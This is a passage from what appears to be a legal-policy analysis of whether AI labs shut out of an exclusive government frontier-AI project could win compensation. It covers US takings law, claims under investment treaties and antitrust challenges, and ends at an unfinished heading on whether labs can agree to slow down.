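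Temporary government control of a business can also be a taking. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a national strike, and the U.S. Supreme Court later held that this was a taking for which a mine's operator could recover compensation. The operator sought all its losses from the period but got about $2,200, the part of those losses caused by wage increases under government management.

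Weights are harder to price because nobody sells a frontier model outright. Courts and arbitrators have had to value unique property before. In the 1990s the government took ownership of Abraham Zapruder's home movie of the Kennedy assassination, and arbitrators set the price at $16 million without a sale of a similar film to go by. The price of a frontier model would be much higher.

The closest thing to a seizure now under discussion is Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 proposal that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies, which he called a "one-time 50 percent tax". He argued that the public should share in the wealth because the companies had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. The law professor Ilya Somin objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate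 AI Firms* that stock is private property, so seizing half of it is a taking. He argues that calling it a tax doesn't change this, because Sanders openly wants the control that comes with the shares, and that if the label were enough, the government could take anyone's house and call that a tax too.

Somin is probably right about a plan that transfers voting shares. Congress could raise a great deal of money from the same companies by taxing their profits, and courts very rarely treat an ordinary tax as a taking. But a profits tax wouldn't give the government control of the labs.

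Somin also points out that a government can get shares in a company by applying pressure or offering subsidies, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel. He thinks this approach also raises legal problems, but fewer than confiscation does. Shareholders have had little success challenging such deals. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded a stake of almost 80% in the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan, and a large shareholder sued for tens of billions of dollars and recovered nothing. A lab that gave up shares for a place in the project would have similar trouble arguing afterward that the deal was a taking.

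### Bans that leave the property with its owner

If the government only bans training, a lab has to argue that the ban is severe enough to count as a taking. Courts have two tests for this, and the simpler one comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state banned building on them. The Supreme Court held that the government must compensate an owner when a rule leaves land with no economically beneficial use, unless the owner never had a right to the forbidden use (opinion reprinted by the Utah Department of Commerce, 2013).

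The Court was much less generous to owners of other kinds of property. It wrote that they should know that "new regulation might even render" their property "economically worthless", at least if its only productive use is to make or sell goods. It cited *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which traders had legally acquired artifacts made with eagle feathers before Congress banned their sale. The traders lost because they could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to look at them. In that case the Court also called lost future profits, which are most of what a frontier lab would lose, "a slender reed upon which to rest a takings claim".

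Most claims about regulation therefore depend on a second test, from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Court considered how much value the owner had lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser (2026) says in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the meaning of the last factor is often mysterious. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station profitably as before.

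Both sides would have something to say on each factor in a case about AI training.

| Factor | The lab's argument | The government's argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic loss | Future models make up most of the company's value | The lab can still rent out its chips and sell its older models |
| Reasonable expectations | Private training was legal when investors paid for it, and the White House rejected licensing as late as June 2026 | Owners of personal property should expect new rules, and the labs' own executives warned of disaster and asked for regulation |
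| Character of the action | The ban moves a business from private companies to a state-backed competitor | The ban prevents a public danger and leaves the lab's property where it is |

The lab would probably try to define its property as narrowly as possible, for example as "the right to train above 10²⁶ operations", because the ban destroys all of that right. Grand Central's owner made the same argument about the right to build above the station, but the Court considered the whole site instead.

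A partial loss of value has to be very large to count as a taking. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking cut the value of one owner's land from about $800,000 to $60,000, by his own estimate, and the Supreme Court still found no taking. Judges on the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large takings suits against the federal government, have usually looked for a loss well above 85%.

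### Training methods as property

A lab's most valuable property may be its knowledge of how to train models. Musser explains that often only trade-secret law protects this knowledge. Patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm, and copyright requires a human author, which weights don't have.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to approve competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking if the data was submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed secrecy, but not if it was submitted before or after, when Monsanto had no such guarantee to rely on.

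A training ban doesn't reveal a lab's secrets, so a takings claim over trade secrets would arise only if the project demanded the lab's methods or copied its weights. The government could reduce the risk of such a claim by announcing in advance that it might share whatever a licensed lab submits. Some scholars think this notice would defeat the claim, but others, according to Musser, think the government can't make a company give up its property to get a license.

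xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is the first real test of these ideas for AI. The law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the sources and size of the datasets and how the developer cleaned them. It applies to models released since January 2022. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made two takings arguments. First, a trade secret is worth something only because competitors can't see it, so forced publication amounts to seizing it. Second, xAI would win under *Penn Central* anyway. It had started investing in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and it claimed that the law would mainly help its competitors.

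On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had made general claims about the industry without alleging that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would reveal so much more. Sokhansanj thinks the law's retroactive reach helps xAI, since the company couldn't have planned for it.

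The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court will have to address its own recent precedent, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon had required drug companies to report how they set prices and allowed the state to publish their trade secrets when the public interest required it. The court refused to strike down the provision. It doubted that the *Lucas* rule covers trade secrets, and it reasoned that drug companies should have expected such a provision after more than a century of regulation.

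AI companies can answer that nobody regulated frontier training until very recently, but each new AI law, even a mild one, weakens that answer. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in highly regulated industries can have any protected expectations in their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). A win for the drug companies would also help AI labs. In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

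### The wartime gold mines

The government's best precedent for a training ban is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 the United States was short of copper and skilled miners. The War Production Board classified gold mines as nonessential and ordered all but the smallest to stop operating within 60 days. It hoped the miners would move to copper mines, but few did. The order lasted until June 1945. Several owners sued for compensation, and six won in the Court of Claims. The government estimated that losing could cost it $30 million to $60 million.

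The U.S. Supreme Court reversed those rulings. The government had not occupied the mines, used their equipment, or forced the owners to sell anything. The Court found that the board had made a reasoned decision to save scarce equipment and labor, and that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation. On this reasoning, a frontier lab's claim looks even weaker than that of the mine owners, who couldn't mine gold at all, because the lab could still sell older models.

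But the differences also matter. The Court relied on the order being temporary and on the country being at war. Gold stays in the ground until the owner can dig again, while a lab's chips and expertise would lose value every year. The War Production Board also didn't mine gold itself, whereas an exclusive project would take over the business it had closed to everyone else, which makes the ban look more like a transfer of property. A court that wanted to rule for a lab would probably start with that last difference.

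The government would have an even easier case if it steered chips to the project without banning anything. During the First World War, it requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, including steel that another company had already contracted to buy at a good price. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the customer nothing because it had taken the steel, not the contract. The government would similarly have to pay a chipmaker for requisitioned chips, but it probably wouldn't owe anything to the lab that had ordered them.

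### Emergencies and public dangers

The government doesn't owe compensation for every loss it causes in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for oil terminals in Manila that the army had blown up before the Japanese could capture them. Musser suggests that AI regulators could rely on this exception, and on the extra freedom that states have traditionally had to protect public health. An order to stop a specific training run that was about to produce a dangerous model would fit the exception fairly well, but a monopoly that takes years to set up and might last until 2045 would not.

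An older line of cases lets the government ban dangerous uses of property without paying. When Kansas outlawed beer, the Supreme Court held in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that a brewer had no takings claim, because banning a use that harms public health or safety is not a taking. In *TakeTok*, Marien uses this history to argue that the government could have banned TikTok without compensating its owner. Marien adds that courts have been reluctant since the 1870s to let the Takings Clause interfere with war and foreign policy. Companies that operate across borders should therefore expect security rules, including a total ban.

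The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's takings claim in December 2024 on the simpler ground that its owner could have sold the app and so hadn't lost everything. The Supreme Court's later ruling addressed only free speech. Marien's argument also fits TikTok better than OpenAI or Anthropic. An American lab does business abroad, but its investors had less reason than TikTok's to expect the US government to close it down as a security risk.

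*Lucas* also limits the public-danger defense. The Court observed that almost any rule can be described as either preventing a harm or providing a benefit, so a legislature can't avoid paying for a total loss of value just by calling the owner's plans harmful. The state has to show that established property or nuisance law already prohibited those plans. For example, the Court said that if a nuclear plant turned out to sit on an earthquake fault, the state could make the owner remove it without compensation.

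A government could argue that training an uncontrollable AI was always a nuisance in this sense. But the project would be doing the same kind of training, and the Court wrote that when similarly situated owners may continue a use, this is usually evidence that the law didn't forbid it. Supporters would reply that the project's safety and security precautions make its training different. They might be right, but they would need evidence.

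### The 1946 atomic patents

Congress has closed a technology to private companies before and promised to pay for some of what it took. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 revoked every patent on an invention useful solely for producing fissionable material or for using it in weapons. If an invention also had other uses, the owner kept the patent but lost the rights to those two uses. The act provided for just compensation in both cases, and Congress kept this provision when it ended most of the government's monopoly on atomic energy in 1954.

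An owner who wanted payment applied to a Patent Compensation Board, made up of Atomic Energy Commission employees. The commission had to consider any defense that an accused infringer could have raised, including that the patent was invalid. It also had to consider how novel, useful and important the invention was, how much anyone had used it, and whether federal money had paid for the research. It could take the owner's development costs into account. These factors did not include the profits an owner might have made from a private atomic industry.

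The best-known payment went to Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues, who had patented a process using slow neutrons that later proved essential for making plutonium. Their representative sued the government for $10 million in 1950, and they settled for $300,000 in 1953. Other claimants took the commission to federal appeals courts, including Fletcher in 1951, the Dutch electronics company Philips in 1963, and an engineer named Hobbs, whose claim over valves for a wartime uranium plant was still in court in 1971, 25 years after the act. None of the three seems to have won a large award.

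Excluded AI firms could cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as evidence that Congress expected to pay compensation when it nationalized a technology. The government could answer that Congress paid only for patents it had revoked, and gave nothing to companies that merely wanted to enter the business. That answer would be less convincing for AI because the labs are already in the business.

### A worked example

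Suppose that investors value a lab at $200 billion. Its chips and data centers are worth $40 billion, its existing models $50 billion, and the models it hopes to train in the future $110 billion. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Suppose the government bans frontier training. The lab can rent its chips to other businesses for somewhat less than they earned before. It can also keep selling its existing models, though customers will leave as the project's models improve. Alternatively, the government could seize the existing models' weights and make the lab delete its copies, but let it go on training new models.

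| | Before | After a training ban | After seizure of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centers | $40 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion |
| Existing models | $50 billion | $35 billion | $0 |
| Future frontier models | $110 billion | $0 | $110 billion |
| Total | $200 billion | $70 billion | $150 billion |
| Loss | | $130 billion (65%) | $50 billion (25%) |

The lab would probably recover nothing for the larger loss. The ban leaves it with $70 billion of property, so the total-loss rule doesn't apply. Its 65% loss is smaller than the brickmaker's, and well below the level at which judges usually find a taking. Most of the loss is future profits, which are weak support for a claim under *Andrus*. The lab could still argue that the ban served a state-backed competitor, and a sympathetic court might agree.

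Even a one-in-ten chance of recovering the full $130 billion would make the lab's claim worth $13 billion, before accounting for legal costs and years of waiting. A government facing several such claims might well prefer to buy the labs out.

The lab would probably win the seizure case, and the main dispute would be over how much the government owed. The government might argue that a free Chinese model would match the seized one within months, so the weights were worth far less than $50 billion. If the government took only a copy, the lab would still have the model but would have lost exclusivity. If the lab's remaining copy were worth $20 billion, the lab would claim $30 billion, relying on *Monsanto*. Its claim would be strongest if it had shared the weights under a promise of secrecy.

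The government might also try to pay less by banning training first and seizing the weights later, when they were worth only $35 billion. Courts generally don't let a government lower the price of property through its own project and then pay the lower price. The lab would have to show that the ban and the seizure were parts of one plan, which shouldn't be hard if the same statute created both.

### Why the remedy is usually money

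A lab that won a takings case would normally receive money rather than permission to train, because the Constitution allows the government to take property if it pays. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges have no reason to block a taking as long as the owner can sue for compensation afterward. The Tucker Act almost always allows such a suit against the federal government, in the Court of Federal Claims. That court generally can't order an agency to drop a policy.

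A court can issue an injunction if the government had no authority to act. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months because no statute allowed the seizure. In a footnote to *Central Eureka*, the Court cited that case for the rule that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction rather than compensation. A lab that mainly wanted to resume training would therefore do better to challenge the agency's authority or reasoning than to seek compensation.

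Courts can also strike down a law that provides no way to get compensation. Musser describes a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients to the public. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2002 because it offered the companies no compensation for their trade secrets. xAI makes a similar argument about AB 2013, which is why it could ask for an injunction. Musser advises legislators to include an arbitration procedure like the one the Supreme Court approved in *Monsanto*, which required companies to have an arbitrator value their data before they went to court. A statute creating an exclusive project could easily include such a procedure, which would make the statute much harder to block.

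Any compensation may also come very late. The gold mine owners waited almost 16 years after the government closed the mines before losing their case in 1958. Foreign owners might also be able to bring claims under investment treaties, as the Swedish energy company Vattenfall did to challenge Germany's nuclear phase-out.

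## Arbitration claims by foreign investors under investment treaties

An investment treaty lets investors from one country claim compensation from another country's government before an international tribunal. Governments have signed more than 2,500 of these treaties. But if an exclusive project ruined an American AI lab, few of its foreign shareholders could bring a treaty claim against the United States, because most come from countries that have no suitable treaty with it.

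### Who could claim against the United States

These treaties protect only foreign investors, so American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not bring a treaty claim against their own government. A foreign shareholder in one of these companies could, if its home country had a treaty in force with the United States that allowed investors to start arbitration. The table lists some well-known foreign investors in American labs.

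| Investor | Home country | Labs it has invested in | Can it take the United States to arbitration? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIC and Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | Yes, under a free trade agreement in force since 2004 |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | xAI | Yes, under a free trade agreement in force since 2009 |
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | No |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | No |
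| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | No |
| Kingdom Holding | Saudi Arabia | xAI | No |

SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, would have gained the right to bring arbitration claims against the United States under the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but the United States withdrew from it in 2017. A 1953 treaty protects Japanese investments but leaves disputes to the two governments, so SoftBank would have to persuade the Japanese government to act on its behalf. Investors from Britain, France, Germany and Canada have no treaty claim against the United States either.

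GIC and Temasek would face another problem as minority shareholders. Tribunals have often let such shareholders claim for a fall in the value of their shares, but the US government argues that its modern agreements don't allow this when a measure harms the company rather than the shareholder's own rights, such as the right to vote or receive dividends.

An investor whose home country has no investment treaty with the host country could hold its shares through a company in a country that does. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*, tribunals may treat this as abusive if the investor could already foresee the dispute. Philip Morris lost its treaty case against Australia because it had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes. MGX could probably still move its shares to a Singapore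 company safely, since no government has proposed an exclusive project, but it would probably be too late once one did. MGX would also need a real business in Singapore, because American treaties generally let the government refuse protection to shell companies with owners from third countries.

Investors might have better options against other members of the project. Blakes' *Canada-China Trade and Investment Opportunities* reports that Canada concluded an investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates in November 2025, when the Emirates promised to invest up to C$70 billion in AI and other industries. If Canada later closed an Emirati-owned AI data center, the owner might have a claim under that treaty.

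American labs could also bring claims abroad, for example if South Korea stopped them from training models at a data center they owned there. Having only Korean customers might not be enough to support a claim. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, warn that a tribunal may see a company with no local presence as a trader rather than an investor.

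### From notice to payment

A claim begins with a formal notice to the government. In January 2026 Greenoaks and Altimeter, two American investment firms with more than $1.5 billion of shares in the online retailer Coupang, gave South Korea notice that they intended to file one. Coupang is listed in New York but makes more than 90% of its sales in Korea, where a data breach had exposed about 33 million customer accounts. In their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026), the firms accused the government of using the breach as a pretext to favor Korean and Chinese competitors. The notice started a 90-day period for negotiation.

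If talks fail, the investor can file its claim. Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Usually each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides or the institution choose a third to preside. Modern American agreements give investors three years to file and make them give up other damages suits over the same measure, so GIC would have to choose between arbitration and a takings suit.

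The tribunal must also decide whether the claimant has an investment. Lightfoot and colleagues explain that ICSID tribunals typically look for a contribution of money or assets, some risk, a long duration and a benefit to the host country's economy. Shares in a lab with American data centers should meet these conditions easily. It is less clear whether data alone would count, and no published award has settled the point.

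A winning investor normally gets money, because American agreements don't let a tribunal order a government to repeal a law. ICSID members must treat an award as a final judgment of their own courts, and most other countries enforce awards under the 1958 New York Convention. Collecting the money can still take years. In September 2026 a federal judge in Washington ordered Spain to pay more than €106 million on an award that a Japanese energy company had won, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*. The creditor may have to find property that Spain uses commercially, since embassies and other property used for government work are usually immune from seizure.

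### What an excluded investor would have to prove

Treaties forbid both direct expropriation, in which the state takes the property, and indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps title but loses most of the investment's value or use. In the earlier example, a training ban cuts a lab's value from $200 billion to $70 billion, so a fund with 5% of the shares would lose $6.5 billion of its $10 billion stake. *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026) describes the usual test as "substantial deprivation", and an investment that keeps 35% of its value may not meet it.

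Almost 95% of treaties also promise fair and equitable treatment, by Lightfoot and colleagues' count. In many of these treaties, that promise protects expectations that the government itself created. Eftekhar suggests that investors who entered a country before it regulated AI could complain that strict new laws upset those expectations. A fund would have trouble making that argument against the United States, whose agreements usually promise only the minimum treatment that customary international law guarantees to foreigners. In *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009), a tribunal read this minimum as prohibiting only egregious and shocking conduct, and rejected a Canadian mining company's claim over California's environmental rules.

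A third standard requires a government to treat foreign investors no worse than its own investors in similar circumstances. A general training ban would hurt GIC no more than an American pension fund with the same shares. A claim would be stronger if a project absorbed American-owned labs and excluded a comparable foreign-owned one. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada*, a tribunal found a breach because Canada had adopted a policy to protect a local competitor.

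Newer treaties give governments more room to protect the public. A letter accompanying the US-Singapore agreement provides that nondiscriminatory rules protecting health or safety are not indirect expropriation, except in rare circumstances. Many older treaties have no such text, though tribunals have sometimes reached the same result. Methanex, a Canadian methanol producer, claimed about $970 million from the United States after California banned a gasoline additive made with methanol. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2005. No tribunal is known to have ordered the United States to pay a foreign investor.

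### Germany's nuclear phase-out

The closest case to a ban on frontier training is Germany's decision to end nuclear power. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned power company, had large stakes in two German nuclear plants, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. In late 2010 Germany extended the lives of its reactors by 12 years on average, but it reversed this decision within months, after the Fukushima accident. A new law closed eight of the country's 17 reactors, including Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, and set closing dates for the others.

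In 2012 Vattenfall filed a claim at ICSID for about €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. It also complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, as did the German companies E.ON and RWE. The court agreed to hear Vattenfall's complaint, although it normally doesn't hear complaints from companies owned by a foreign state.

In December 2016 the court upheld the phase-out and ruled that it wasn't an expropriation, because the state hadn't acquired the plants. But it required the government to make up for two narrower losses. Vattenfall and RWE could no longer produce all the electricity that a 2002 law had promised them, and some owners had invested in their plants relying on the 2010 extension.

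Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, which the court found inadequate in 2020. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, about 30% of its arbitration claim, and RWE received €880 million. Vattenfall then dropped the arbitration before the tribunal decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

The treaty claim probably strengthened Vattenfall's bargaining position, but it can't explain why Germany paid RWE, which as a German company had no such claim. The constitutional ruling was probably more important. American labs could not count on a similar ruling, because German courts can require compensation for regulation that falls short of expropriation, and American takings law doesn't provide for this.

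Vattenfall would also find it much harder to bring its treaty claim today, because EU law no longer accepts Energy Charter arbitration between a member state and an investor from another member state. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* involved four investors from EU countries and one from Switzerland who had claimed against Poland together. Only the Swiss investor's part of the award survived. EU investors in another EU country that belongs to an exclusive project would therefore probably have to rely on national courts.

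### National security as a defense

Governments would probably defend an exclusive project as a security measure. How well that defense worked would depend on the treaty's wording, as two claims over the same canceled contract show. In 2011 India canceled a deal that gave a start-up called Devas the use of scarce satellite spectrum, partly because the military wanted the spectrum. Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim under one treaty, and Deutsche Telekom, which owned about a fifth of Devas, brought a claim under another.

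India's treaty with Mauritius allowed any action "directed to" protecting essential security. The tribunal found that security accounted for 60% of the cancellation and made India pay only for the rest, about $111 million plus interest. India's treaty with Germany allowed only restrictions that were necessary for security. The tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case rejected India's defense entirely and awarded about $93 million plus interest. If a project had both safety and commercial aims, investors could similarly dispute how much of the ban was necessary for security.

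The United States would have a stronger defense than India did, because its newer agreements give the government more discretion over when the security exception applies. The exception in its 1991 treaty with Argentina covers measures "necessary" for essential security, and after Argentina's 2001 financial crisis, tribunals disagreed about whether it excused the country's emergency laws. The exception in the Singapore agreement covers measures that a government "considers necessary", so a tribunal could probably review only whether the government was acting in good faith. The Korean agreement goes further and requires tribunals to accept the exception whenever a government invokes it. In 2024, a tribunal dismissed an American property developer's claim against Colombia under a similar requirement.

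Some treaties also exclude certain security decisions from arbitration. In June 2025, Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to stop operating in Canada, ten years after the company set up there. Hikvision challenged the order in the Federal Court and threatened a treaty claim, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. The treaty may not help Hikvision, because certain decisions under the Investment Canada Act, the law Canada used, are not open to arbitration, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Legal considerations regarding the renewed Canada-China relationship for cross-border investors*. The order appears to remain in effect, according to Davies' *Investment Canada Act*.

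Sweden has less protection under its 1982 treaty with China, which has no general security exception. Swedish regulators excluded the Chinese company Huawei from the country's 5G networks in 2020, and Huawei filed an ICSID claim in January 2022, reportedly for about $550 million. Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reported that the tribunal refused to decide Sweden's objections separately because it found them too closely tied to the main dispute. The tribunal held a hearing in late 2024, and no award appears to be public.

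The Danish phone company TDC NET got a faster decision from its national courts. In June 2026, a Copenhagen court ordered the state to pay it about $12 million for making it remove Huawei equipment, as Xu (2026) reports in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*. The court found that the removal order went beyond regulation. An excluded lab's customers and lenders might likewise recover something in national courts well before its foreign shareholders won an arbitration award.

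### When many states act through one project

An investor could bring a claim against a member state of a joint project only if it was protected by a treaty with that state and had an investment there that the state's own conduct had harmed. If the United States banned training at a lab in California, GIC would have to claim against the United States, even if twenty governments had voted for the ban. Investors could not use the treaties against the project itself, which would not have signed them, whether or not it had immunity.

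The United States might argue that it was only carrying out the project's decision. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), a tribunal accepted that Hungary would not be liable merely for doing what a binding EU decision required. But the EU was a party to the treaty in that case, and an AI project probably wouldn't be. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules of international law, has proposed that states shouldn't be able to avoid their obligations by acting through an organization.

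The founders could reduce this risk through the project's founding treaty. The Trans-Pacific Partnership let each member block investor claims over tobacco regulation, and the founding treaty could do the same for limits on AI training. It would generally prevail over conflicting investment treaties that the same states had signed earlier.

Such a clause would bind only the states that joined, so Singapore's investors would keep their rights if Singapore stayed out. The United States could ask Singapore to agree on an official interpretation of their trade agreement, which would bind tribunals, or withdraw from it on about six months' notice. Withdrawal works less well with many older treaties, which protect existing investments for ten years or more afterward. A ban ordered by the UN Security Council would avoid most of these problems because duties under the UN Charter override other treaties,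 but any permanent member could veto it.

### Do threatened claims stop governments?

In other industries, the threat of a treaty claim has sometimes led governments to soften or delay a rule. In 2009 Vattenfall claimed about €1.4 billion over environmental conditions on a coal plant in Hamburg, and the authorities relaxed some of them in a settlement. New Zealand delayed plain packaging for cigarettes while it waited for the result of Philip Morris's claim against Australia, although Australia itself kept its law.

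South Korea didn't back down over Coupang either. The US investors Greenoaks and Altimeter wrote that their "primary goal is corrective action", and three more investors joined them in February. They had also petitioned the US government to investigate Korea's conduct as a trade matter, but withdrew the petition in March while keeping the option of arbitration, according to MLex's *Coupang's US investors drop USTR petition, still pursue arbitration under FTA* (2026). In June, Korea's privacy regulator fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won, about $460 million, as Lee (2026) reports in *Coupang's Korean dominance*.

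The threat may still have reduced the fine. The law allows fines of up to 3% of annual sales, or about 1.1 trillion won for Coupang, so the regulator imposed less than 60% of the apparent maximum. But the regulator can exclude sales unrelated to the violation, which could explain the difference without any foreign pressure. A Seoul court rejected Coupang's challenge to 423 billion won of the fines in November, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026).

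The Dutch government retreated in its dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, though probably not because of a treaty. In September 2025 it used an emergency law to intervene in the company and accused its Chinese owner, Wingtech, of improperly moving production assets and technology out of Europe. Wingtech gave notice of a treaty dispute on October 15 and sought up to $8 billion (Sterling, 2026, *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure*). The minister suspended his order on November 19.

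By then China had restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, which carmakers needed. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) notes that the suspension followed talks among China, the United States and the Netherlands, and an announcement that exports would resume. Wingtech still didn't regain control, because a Dutch court had separately placed most of its Nexperia shares in a trust. Wingtech has also sued in China, and lawyers doubt it will recover the full $8 billion through arbitration, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*.

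These cases can't show how often treaties deter governments, because a ministry that quietly drops a plan after legal advice leaves little evidence. Some governments pay to avoid a dispute. Britain paid the Chinese company CGN £100 million when it removed CGN from the Sizewell C nuclear project, according to Wolters Kluwer.

Treaty claims would probably be a bigger concern for a smaller member of an AI project than for the United States, which has a strong legal defense on national security grounds and few investment treaties with the home countries of the labs' main foreign backers. Gulf funds and SoftBank would have more influence through their own governments, which could threaten to withhold investment that the project or its members wanted.

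## Competition-law challenges to an authorized monopoly

Excluded firms could also challenge an exclusive project as an illegal monopoly. Their chances would depend mostly on who had created it. American courts would almost certainly uphold a monopoly that Congress had granted, but they might break up the same arrangement if private labs had created it with only encouragement from officials. In the European Union, a monopoly can be illegal even when a government has created it by law.

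### When Congress grants the monopoly

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade and forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and injured companies can all bring antitrust suits, and a winning company normally recovers three times its losses.

The Sherman Act is an ordinary statute, so Congress can make exceptions to it. A later law that gave the project the exclusive right to train models above a set limit would prevail over the act. An excluded lab also couldn't use the act to sue companies for lobbying for the project, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that asking the government for a law that hurts competitors doesn't violate the act.

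A federal agency running the project would have further protection. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a company that had lost its contract to make mail sacks accused the Postal Service of trying to monopolize their production. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Postal Service because the Sherman Act applies to a "person", and the Postal Service is part of the federal government, which isn't one. Congress partly reversed the result in 2006 by applying antitrust law to postal products outside the letter monopoly.

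*Flamingo* might not protect a joint AI project. The Court left open whether the Sherman Act covers a federal corporation, and an international organization wouldn't be part of the US government. The organization would have to rely on the statute that created its monopoly, or on immunity from suit.

If Congress regulated frontier training without mentioning antitrust, the project's members could claim an implied exemption. Courts rarely grant one, but the Supreme Court did in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), where investors accused banks of rigging sales of new shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission already supervised those sales closely, and antitrust suits might have punished conduct that the agency allowed. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers and gave no explanation. The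 exchange had statutory power to regulate its members, but the Court exempted it only as far as the statute required. A lab that a consortium expelled without giving reasons could cite *Silver*.

### Why official encouragement is not enough

During the Depression, federal officials wanted oil companies to stabilize gasoline prices. The major companies bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep prices up, and prosecutors charged them with price fixing. The companies argued that officials had known about and approved the plan. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected that defense and upheld the convictions, because Congress had created a formal procedure for granting immunity and the companies hadn't used it.

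AI companies have also received informal encouragement. In September 2026, technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. A day later, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns consumer protection rather than antitrust, but a lab that relied on the White House signing for legal protection would take a similar risk.

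Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they follow a government-approved "voluntary agreement." The government must find that national defense requires the agreement, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. Officials must publish the agreement and attend the meetings, and it expires after five years unless they renew it. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Such an agreement could probably protect labs that pooled their chips for a joint training run, but it would give them no power to stop anyone else from training.

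Congress can also keep antitrust law in force. Section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applied it to the civilian atomic industry, as Attorney General Brownell explained in his speech *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise* (1957). The Atomic Energy Commission had to ask for the attorney general's advice on competition before granting a commercial license, although it could put defense or safety first. Excluded AI firms would want a similar clause in any statute creating a frontier AI project, because it would defeat most claims of implied exemption from antitrust law.

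### Can labs agree to slow down?

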